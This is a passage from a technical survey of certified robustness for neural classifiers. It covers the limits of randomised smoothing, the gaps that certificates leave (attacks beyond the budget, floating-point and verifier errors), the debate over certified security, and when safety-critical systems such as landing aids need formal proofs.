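Cohen and colleagues had suggested that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but three papers from February 2020 showed that no noise can do much better for ℓ∞. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered any noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel value. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. The random shifts mostly cancel out,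 so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who moves every value by r in the same direction changes the total by rd. The attack therefore overcomes the noise once r is around σ/√d, though the exact value depends on pA and pB.

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, their bound implies that no noise of this kind could guarantee an ℓ∞ radius above about 2.3/255 on an ImageNet photograph. Gaussian noise guarantees 0.76/255, so no alternative could guarantee a radius more than about three times as large.

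In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allowed the shifts to depend on one another and proved that guaranteeing a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixel values. They concluded that converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ certificates by dividing the radius by √d is almost optimal.

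In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) extended the limit to noise that varies from one image to another. They also found that changing the noise does help for the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. At an ℓ1 budget of 4, uniform noise gave 25% certified accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 14% for the best earlier method.

High resolution is not always a disadvantage, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of a picture stays recognisable under heavier noise. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. If σ can grow in proportion to the image's width, and therefore to √d, the ℓ∞ radius need not shrink. But the extra pixels of a real photograph also contain new detail, and a classifier that relies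 on this detail will lose accuracy under the heavier noise.

The limits apply to methods that use only the frequency of each label under noise. Yang and colleagues note that an existing method that uses more information about the base classifier certifies larger radii, but it was 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing.

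## What a robustness certificate does not cover

A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same within a stated distance of one input, but not that the prediction is right or that the next input will also have a certificate. It also does not ensure that an attacker will stay within that distance, or that the running program behaves like the network in the proof.

### Constant but wrong predictions

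*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a random classifier that gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. By the formula for randomised smoothing, its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ, at every image, but it would be right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both certified and correct. A deployed system doesn't know the correct label, so it can report that a prediction is certified but not whether it is correct.

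A certificate may still be some evidence that a prediction is right. Wong and Kolter found that the images their MNIST network misclassified tended to lie closer to a decision boundary than the ones it classified correctly. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite a similar finding that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust. But an attacker can look for exceptions to these tendencies.

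### From test images to new inputs

Published certificates cover test images, but users care about the images a system will receive later. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof for one set of examples "gives no proof about any other example", so they do not consider certified networks provably correct in the way some cryptographic algorithms are.

Statistics partly fills this gap. Suppose the n test images are a random sample of those the system will meet. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured certified accuracy exceeds the true one by t or more is at most

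exp(−2nt²).

With 10,000 test images, we can be 95% confident that the true certified accuracy is no more than 1.2 percentage points below the measured one. With 500 images, as Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet, the margin is 5.5 points. Mangal and colleagues proved that the true certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget ε. They assume that images with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart and that a change within the budget never alters the correct label.

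The statistical argument fails if the new images differ in kind from the test images, or if the developer tuned the network on the test images. It also applies only to the average over randomly drawn images. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will look for one without a certificate, and if the network has 66% certified accuracy, the attacker has about a third of the images to choose from.

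### Certificates for inputs as they arrive

A system can instead compute a certificate for each input it receives. If an attacker has already altered that input, the certificate covers the region around the altered version, but it still gives some information about the original. Let x be the original input, z the input received and R the certified radius at z.

1. Suppose the attacker moved the input by at most ε, so ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.
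2. If R is at least ε, the original x lies inside the certified region around z.
3. The prediction is constant throughout that region, so f(z) = f(x).

The system therefore gives the same output for z as it would have given for the original, which it never received. If it would have misclassified the original, it also misclassifies z.

Wong and Kolter built a detector that rejects every input it cannot certify at ε. It catches every adversarial example within that budget, because a certificate for an altered image guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε of it, including the original.

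The detector's false-alarm rates follow from the error rates in the paper. The MNIST network misclassified 1.80% of clean images, and 5.82% were either misclassified or uncertified. The difference, 4.02%, is the share of clean images that the network classified correctly but the detector would reject. The table gives the same calculation for two other datasets.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Misclassified | Misclassified or uncertified | Correct but rejected |
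|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.80% | 5.82% | 4.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 0.1 | 21.73% | 34.53% | 12.80% |
| Human activity, from sensor readings | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.90% | 14.10% |

Even the lowest of these rates is four times the 1% rate at which Carlini and Wagner recommend evaluating detectors. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the detector would be useless because the verifier could not certify any correctly classified image.

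An attacker can also cause extra rejections. With a Lipschitz certificate, moving an image by ε can lower its certified radius by up to ε. A system that answers only when the radius is at least ε is therefore guaranteed to answer under attack only if the original image's radius was at least 2ε. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and 68.6% at twice that budget. With a run-time check at 36/255, it would answer correctly on 81.7% of clean images and on at least 68.6% of images under attack. For the 13.1% certified at the smaller budget but not the larger, an attacker might force a rejection but could not cause a wrong answer.

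*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, a 2021 paper, describes a more powerful attack for someone who can tamper with the training process or data. The attacker trains the network to lose its certificates whenever a simple mark appears in the image. On MNIST, adding the mark lowered the share of certified images by up to 85 percentage points. Computing certificates in advance does not reveal the attack, because the test images do not contain the mark.

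### Changes outside the norm ball

The argument for run-time certificates depends on the attacker staying within the budget, but many real attacks exceed it. Mangal and colleagues list printed glasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Such attacks change a few pixels by a large amount. Turning a 5 × 5 block of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white changes 75 colour values by 1. The ℓ2 norm of that change is 8.7, about 20 times the largest of the three budgets that researchers usually report for Lipschitz certificates.

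Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can look harmless, but if the picture contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, the values along that edge change by 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ change. In malware detection, the size of the change may not matter. Carlini and colleagues note that the altered program only has to keep its malicious behaviour and evade the detector.

A certificate for one norm also gives only weak protection under another. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers a change of eight steps to every colour value at once, but not a change of nine steps to a single value. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for an input with d values. An ℓp certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of only

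min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

For p = 2 and q = ∞, this is the division by √d that limits smoothing on large images.

Researchers can certify some other changes by describing them with a few numbers and limiting those numbers instead of the pixels. Mangal and colleagues cite several projects that do this for rotations and related transformations. A rotation depends only on its angle. To cover every rotation of up to 10 degrees, a verifier can divide the range into short intervals, bound each pixel's value over each interval, and check the resulting boxes with the usual methods. The certificate then covers every angle in the range, but not a rotated image that also has a sticker on it.

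Certificates against patches can use voting. Suppose a system cuts a 32-pixel-wide image into 32 overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide and wrapping around at the edge, and classifies each strip separately. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight strips, so it can move at most eight votes from the leading label to the runner-up. If the leading label is more than 16 votes ahead, no patch of that width can change the result, regardless of its position or content. The drawback is that the strips are harder to classify because each contains little of the object.

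### Large certified radii for wrong labels

An attacker who can exceed the budget may even obtain a certificate for the wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with an attack that looks for large changes that are hard to see. For each wrong label they tried, their Shadow Attack searched for a change δ that maximises

−L(x + δ) − a · C(δ) − b · TV(δ) − c · D(δ).

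L is the loss for the wrong label, so lowering it makes the classifier more confident in that label. The other terms penalise visible changes. C grows with the overall shift in each colour, TV with differences between neighbouring pixels, and D with differences between the changes to red, green and blue. The result is usually a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can have a large norm without looking like noise.

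Ghiasi and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing using the loss averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image. The attack changes the image so that most of the copies receive the same wrong label, and that agreement produces a large certified radius. It found a wrongly labelled version of every image on which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. The table compares the average certified radii.

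| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii than the natural ones. On ImageNet, their radii were slightly larger at the lowest noise level but not at higher levels. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

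They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with a mixture of interval and CROWN bounds. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the larger networks produced certified wrong labels for about 33% of the attacked images on average, and certified correct labels for only about 29% of natural images.

All these certificates are true, because no image within the certified radius of the attacked one has a different label. The original image does, but it lies outside that radius. The attack does not count as a break under the rules that Carlini and colleagues set out for testing defences, since the defence's guarantee does not cover changes of that size. But it means we cannot treat a large radius as a sign that nobody has tampered with an image.

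Certificates can also help attackers find smaller adversarial changes. No adversarial example lies within the certified radius, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip that region. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) describes an attack that used this information to find the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and to reduce the median size of the change by more than 10%. The paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That would hinder outsiders, but a white-box attacker can compute the certificates themselves.

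### Exact proofs and inexact arithmetic

The certificate may also be false for the network in use. Most proofs assume the network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. The computer rounds the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

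*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed how to find inputs for which complete verifiers had given false proofs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) searched for adversarial examples inside certified radii, where none should exist. The search succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and 15% on an MNIST network, when ordinary floating-point software measured the size of the changes. The paper's remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding errors can only make a certificate more cautious.

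That remedy makes a proof about the exact network reliable, but the deployed network may behave differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how large the difference can be. They started with Wong and Kolter's MNIST network and added a neuron that computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

Researchers built a network containing a neuron that outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. An output of 0 makes the network give wrong labels, so it classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They then tested ten verifier set-ups, each on a version of the network that misbehaved at a precision the verifier did not use, and all ten issued false certificates.

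Other versions of the network depended on the order in which the computer added a long list of numbers. One had 0.11% accuracy when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in groups of ten. Every verifier detected it. Another misbehaved in only one of the eight environments tested, and six of the ten verifier set-ups missed it. Every verifier missed the hardest version, although none of the eight environments made it misbehave.

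These attacks require control over the network's weights, so they mainly threaten organisations that verify a model supplied by someone else. An honestly trained network has no neuron designed to turn a rounding error into a wrong label. Rounding errors are most likely to invalidate its certificates when the proven margin is close to zero, and a developer can guard against this by requiring a larger margin.

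Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and order of operations in the deployed system and making the verifier follow them exactly, but they do not offer a verifier that does this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) similarly treats the network's implementation as a program to verify.

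### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier's code can also contain bugs, which are hard to notice. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may still be wrong, because counterexamples can be hard to find. At VNN-COMP 2023, for instance, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every task in a vision transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found that the proofs were unsound.

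Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by building networks with known adversarial examples that attacks rarely find. For each network, they chose ten random inputs and a random altered version of each within the budget. They then trained the network with two aims:

1. Misclassify each chosen altered input, but only by a small margin, so that it does not attract gradient-based attacks.
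2. Classify everything else nearby correctly, using adversarial training against the perturbations found in the last 300 passes through the data.

One test of verifiers used only adversarial examples that AutoAttack and PGD, run with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find. This left 206 examples across 26 small networks. Any proof of robustness that a verifier reports for one of these cases is wrong, because an adversarial example is known to exist.

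α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of values with its mean. Both tools relied on the same software library, which assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap and gave no warning when they did. Its developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 90% to 100% of the inputs on three networks, probably because of a fault in how it used an outside solver. None of the tools gave a false proof on the other 21 networks.

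Agreement between verifiers is weak evidence that they are correct because, as the shared library shows, two tools can make the same mistake for the same reason. Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues note that this works only with particular verifiers. VNN-COMP has used a version of SoundnessBench since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every task in that version has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of them probably has a bug.

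Competition organisers also have to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs that broke the task's limits by a small tolerance. With a budget of 0.1, for example, one tool could prove that no adversarial example exists while another returned one at a distance of 0.1000001, and both answers could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter check for 2026. The input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use its answer to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding in the software can still affect the result in the closest cases.

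### The dispute over certified security

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They worry that words like "guarantee" will lead people to trust a model too much and neglect other protections. They think the only reliable information practitioners can act on is the absence of a certificate, which is a sign that a prediction may be easy to change.

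Some critics accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect false confidence to undo much of the benefit. So far there is little evidence for or against this prediction about how people will behave. Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that few practitioners had adopted certified defences.

Mangal and colleagues defend certification because, they argue, any secure model must at least resist small changes. They also argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. Norms are crude, but they allow proofs. Certificates for rotations and other changes build on the same methods.

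The two papers' claims about run-time certificates are both correct, but they seem to contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. Mangal and colleagues prove that a certified input "is not an adversarial example", assuming that the attacker stays within the budget and counting an input as adversarial only if the attack changed its label. Cullen and colleagues allow changes of any size, and state that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. They agree that the prediction cannot change if the attacker stays within the budget.

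The disagreement therefore depends on whether anything keeps attackers within the budget. For images, usually nothing does, because someone who can change every pixel by 8/255 can also change it by 9/255, with only the added risk that a person might notice. The Shadow Attack makes changes that are large in norm but hard to see, which suggests that norms measure this risk poorly. Cullen and colleagues have the stronger case on this point.

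The claim that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement is more defensible. Carlini and colleagues consider it almost certain that a model vulnerable to norm-bounded changes is also vulnerable under more realistic threat models. The main exception is an attacker who cannot control individual pixels. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot slightly change every pixel in the camera image, so a network could resist stickers and still fail the norm-bounded test.

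## When a defence without a guarantee is not enough

Certificates leave many gaps, and certified networks usually make more errors on ordinary inputs than networks with heuristic defences. Some researchers still argue that certain systems need certificates, because one successful attack would do too much harm.

### The argument for proofs

Two papers from 2018 make the argument in much the same way. Wong and Kolter describe an arms race in which each new defence lasts only until somebody finds a new attack. They call this untenable for high-stakes systems, because having a classifier fooled "just once" could be extremely costly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, conclude that only defences that withstand every attack within a certain class can end the race. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

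1. An attacker picks the input on which the system does worst, not a typical one.
2. Tests cover only the attacks that somebody has already thought of and tried.
3. A successful attack causes severe harm that nobody can undo.
4. Therefore, the evidence that the system is safe must cover every attack within its threat model.

Only a provable defence can supply such evidence.

The record of broken defences supports the claim about tests, which even critics of certificates accept. Cullen and colleagues describe heuristic defences as responses to particular attacks, which fail once an attacker finds a single route the defender left open. Raghunathan and colleagues add that training against a known attack can favour weights on which that attack works poorly, as happens when single-step training collapses.

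The argument also makes the unstated assumptions that nothing else would stop a wrong prediction from causing harm, that the threat model describes what attackers can really do, and that the certified network does not cause more harm through ordinary errors than it prevents. Most objections dispute one of these assumptions.

### Why failure rates do not settle the matter

Engineers trust many systems without a proof because tests show that they rarely fail. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n independent inputs is

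1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some small p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

Nobody can run enough trials to show that a failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, discuss aircraft equipment that must fail less than once per billion hours. Supporting that figure takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is roughly 340,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 systems running continuously. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

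In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined a possible shortcut, in which developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. They applied this method to six programs. Finding just the last fault that had to be fixed to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that doubts about the test set-up then limit what anyone can conclude.

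Even three billion hours of normal operation would not be evidence that a system can withstand attacks, because an attacker changes which inputs the system receives. Suppose a vision system misreads one camera frame in 10¹⁵. At ten frames a second, it would make an error about once in three million years. But an attacker who finds such a frame and can show it to the camera could cause a failure on every attempt.

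Testers can measure the success rate of attacks instead, but the same formula shows that an attacker who keeps trying can be likely to succeed even when that rate is low. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent tries (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A defence that cuts the rate to 0.1% raises the number of tries needed for the same chance to about 3,000. That may be enough protection if every try costs money or risks exposure, but not if the attacker can automate the tries for almost nothing.

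The calculation requires the tries to be independent. Repeating an attack on the same image gives the same result unless the network or the attack uses randomness, so the attacker needs different images or methods. An attacker who must get one particular file past a detector has fewer chances than one who can use any of a thousand files.

If a certificate is valid, no change within the budget can alter the prediction, however many times the attacker tries. The proof or its assumptions may be wrong, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. But more tries do not make such an error more likely. If there is a 1% chance that the proof or its assumptions are wrong, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding on a certified input is at most 1%. Against a heuristic defence, an attack with a fixed, nonzero chance of success on each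 independent try will almost certainly succeed eventually.

### What real attackers do

One objection is that few attackers use the methods researchers study. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples a low priority.

In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. A security company gave them about 9,000 pages from July 2022 on which its deep-learning detector had been uncertain. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely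 at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

Human skill can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure the resources an attack takes, including the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

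*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about programs that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can rarely see such a program's gradients or query it, and the measurements it relies on constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks on these programs are burdensome and achieve little.

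This evidence has limits. The phishing sample contained only pages that had made the detector uncertain, so it excluded any attacks that the detector had confidently misclassified. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot prove" that real attackers do not compute gradients. Past incidents are also a poor guide to systems not yet in wide use.

A gradient-based attack was also the easy option on at least one production system. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to a suitable malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) altered malicious files so that Magika would send them to the wrong scanner, which was less work than fooling the scanners themselves. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones, so the researchers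 could run a white-box attack on their own computers. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. With Google's permission, they also showed that such files could get through the whole Gmail pipeline.

Automation may make such attacks more common. Carlini and colleagues found with AutoAdvExBench that AI agents can already break some published defences for a few dollars per attempt. Cruder methods may therefore lose much of their cost advantage.

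The objection weakens the case for the usual certificates more than it weakens the argument's premises. An attacker who works by trial and error still looks for inputs on which the system fails. Yuan, Hao and colleagues note in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that phishing pages built to evade detectors occur outside research. But if such a page looks nothing like the training data, a proof about small changes to familiar pages offers no protection against it.

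### The cost in ordinary errors

A certified model may also make more ordinary mistakes than it prevents. Whether it does depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers alter a share a of all inputs and always fool the ordinary network. The certified network has a clean accuracy that is lower by g, and a certified accuracy of c. In the worst case, it gets every attacked image without a certificate wrong. It then still makes fewer errors overall if

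a/(1 − a) > g/c.

For the largest LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10, g is about 0.023 and c is 0.817 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, so the certified network does better once attacks make up about 3% of inputs. On ImageNet, where g is 0.195 and c is 0.412, attacks would have to make up about 32% of inputs, a share that few systems face.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. An ordinary misread frame may do no harm if the next one is read correctly, whereas an attacker can choose the most damaging error and repeat it. If an error caused by an attack does r times as much harm as an ordinary one, the right-hand side of the condition becomes g/(rc). With r = 1,000, the ImageNet network is worth using once attackers alter about one image in 2,100. But where ordinary errors can also kill, r may be close to 1, and the loss of accuracy is a strong reason not to use the certified network.

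A heuristic defence usually lowers accuracy less than a provable one. Fenaux and colleagues compared published models, most of them with heuristic defences. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 87.7% for the defended models and 94.0% for the undefended ones. On ImageNet, the averages were 71.7% and 75.8%.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network classifies 73.7% of images correctly under known attacks, while the best certified accuracy is about 40%. A new attack would have to cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy almost in half before the certified network was sure to do better. A developer who chooses the certified network therefore gives up a lot of accuracy to guard against an attack that may not exist.

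A system could also run both networks and act only when the certified network certifies its label and the accurate network predicts the same label. An attack within the budget could then cause a wrong answer only on images that the certified network misclassifies even without an attack. But on ImageNet, the system would give no answer for many images, so it would suit only tasks with a safe fallback.

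### Proofs about the wrong threat

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, argued that aviation authorities and other regulators should not yet require provable defences. One reason was that verifiers could not handle large enough networks, a limit that has since eased. The more lasting objection is that researchers chose norm budgets to suit the available methods, and these budgets describe neither natural disturbances nor real attacks well.

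Valentin also pointed out that a certificate covers very little of the input space. If inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ certificate with a budget of 0.1 covers at most 0.2ᵈ of the volume. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 10⁻²¹⁴⁷. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because almost all of the input space is random noise that no camera would produce. Valentin acknowledged that certificates might cover a larger share of realistic images, but knew of no study that had measured this. A system that computes a certificate for each input as it arrives also does not need to cover the whole space.

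The choice of threat model is harder to justify, because many real attacks exceed the perturbation budget. One remedy is to base the proof on the task instead of a pixel norm.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, train a network to estimate a camera's position and orientation from an image of a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. They use the object's geometry and the camera's specifications to calculate the ideal image from any viewpoint. They use this model to train the network and prove a limit on its error, including for images outside the training data. An ordinary robustness certificate shows only that a prediction stays constant, but this proof also shows that the estimate is close to the truth.

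The guarantee applies only under narrow conditions. The object must be fully visible, and the camera must be within a set range of positions. Two clearly different viewpoints must not produce the same image, and the real image, reduced to black and white, may differ from the ideal one by only a limited number of pixels. A large sticker or a patch of snow on the marking could change more pixels than this limit allows.

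### Safeguards outside the model

A vulnerable model can be part of a safe system if something else blocks the attack or limits the damage. Restricting access is the simplest safeguard. Fenaux and colleagues argue that keeping the weights secret prevents white-box attacks, and that query limits hinder attackers who learn from the model's answers. Neither measure stops an attacker who builds an adversarial example on a different model and needs only one try on the target.

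A network's weights are also harder to keep secret than a password. Carlini and colleagues say that a good secret should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system. Replacing weights means retraining the network, and attackers can use the network's answers to build an imitation. Fresh random noise for each prediction meets both requirements.

Several layers of checks can make up for a weak model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which the early layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and only a few cases reach the deep-learning model at the end. The system does not respond immediately, so attackers cannot easily tell which layer caught them.

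Redundant sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If a camera and a radio receiver each gave a dangerous error on one landing in 100,000, and the errors were independent, both would fail on one landing in ten billion. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence. Experiments with separately written versions of the same program cast doubt on it, and confirming it at such low failure rates would take more testing than is possible.

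Two neural networks that take input from the same camera provide particularly poor redundancy, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. An attacker would probably need two separate attacks to defeat both a camera and a radio receiver.

Human review works if there is time for it and the right cases reach the reviewer. The security company's experts could examine uncertain phishing pages by hand, but a page that makes the model confidently wrong would never reach them.

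Safeguards like these can make a proof about the model unnecessary. The developer then needs evidence that the safeguard would withstand the same attacker. That evidence may be easier to obtain if the safeguard is simpler than a neural network.

### When to require a proof

The argument and the objections to it suggest five conditions under which heuristic evidence is too weak:

1. An attacker can influence the input, and can study the model or a good imitation of it.
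2. The attacker can make enough tries for the chance of success to be unacceptable. If an attack works 1% of the time, even ten independent tries give a chance of almost 10%.
3. One success could cause death, injury or comparable harm.
4. Nobody could reverse the harm or stop it in time.
5. No independent safeguard would reliably catch the wrong prediction.

If one of these conditions clearly fails, a well-tested heuristic defence may be enough. For example, Valentin argues that a developer can ignore adversarial examples if there is no adversary, because such inputs are very unlikely to arise by chance. That is reasonable for most systems, but even very unlikely inputs matter for a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours. Carlini and colleagues also point out that resistance to a strong attacker is good evidence of resistance to unforeseen accidents.

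If all five conditions hold and someone can specify the threat mathematically, the developer should have to prove that the system withstands it. If nobody can specify the threat this way, neither kind of defence is adequate, and the prediction should not control anything dangerous on its own. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that when nobody can show software to be reliable enough, society can either openly accept a higher risk or decide not to use it.

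The table applies these conditions to three systems.

| | Spam filter | Malware detector | Camera-based landing aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can send any message | Can send any file, and sometimes has the weights | Can place objects near the runway |
| Number of tries | Almost unlimited | Many | Few on real aircraft, unlimited on a copy |
| Harm from one success | Usually small | Moderate to severe | Possibly many deaths |
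| Reversible? | Yes | Often only in part | No |
| Independent safeguards | Several | Several | Several today, perhaps fewer in future |
| Can anyone specify the threat? | No | Only loosely | In part |

A spam filter does not need a proof. If 1% of a million unwanted messages get through, people have to delete 10,000 of them, and halving the rate halves the nuisance. The average failure rate is therefore the right measure, even though attackers choose the inputs. A message that tricks someone into giving away a bank password does more harm, but nobody can mathematically define every text that might do so, so protection has to come from other measures, such as requiring a second step to log in.

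Stronger evidence is more justified for a malware detector, but the usual proofs fit the problem badly. An attacker can change a malicious file by any amount as long as the file still does its damage, so a certificate for changes of up to 50 bytes would only lead attackers to change more than that.

Google instead deployed a heuristic defence that Nasr and colleagues had developed. An attacker with ample resources who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it 20% of the time. At that rate, 14 independent attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one success. The defence was meant to ensure that Magika was "no longer the weakest link", which is a reasonable aim as long as there are other checks after Magika. Running every specialised scanner on every file would remove the dependence on Magika, but Gmail uses Magika partly to avoid doing that.

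The landing aid comes closest to meeting all five conditions, depending on what else guides the aircraft. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) lists current safeguards, including two pilots, radio beams from the ground and GPS, but notes that the industry is moving towards single-pilot flights and more automation. Heuristic evidence may be enough if pilots use the camera only to cross-check other instruments, but if the camera alone guides the landing, a single wrong estimate close to the ground could cause a crash.

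Attacks of this kind are plausible. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) presents an attack that takes control of a camera-guided drone with printed patterns, optimising both the patterns and their positions. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, and the same probably applies to aircraft. That makes attacks rarer, but someone who wants to cause a crash may not be motivated by money.

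Existing run-time checks were not designed to stop such an attacker. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals. It works as follows:

1. A network locates known points of the runway, such as its corners, in the camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location.
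2. The system calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those points.
3. It works out where the points should appear from that position.
4. It rejects the result if the predicted and expected points differ by more than the uncertainties can explain.

This check catches errors that are inconsistent with the shape of the runway. But four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six, which leaves two for the check. An attacker could pass it by moving all four corners to where they would appear from a different position.

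A landing system that relies on the camera alone should therefore have a proof, and researchers have begun to produce some. *LARD 2.0* (2026) cites work by Kouvaros and colleagues that gives robustness guarantees for networks that locate such points. Santa Cruz and colleagues' method can also bound the error in the estimated position, but only while a known marking is fully visible and nearly undisturbed. Until proofs also cover patches, bad weather and damaged markings, the aircraft needs a second source of guidance that an attack on the camera cannot affect.

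## How safety-critical industries and their rules treat robustness

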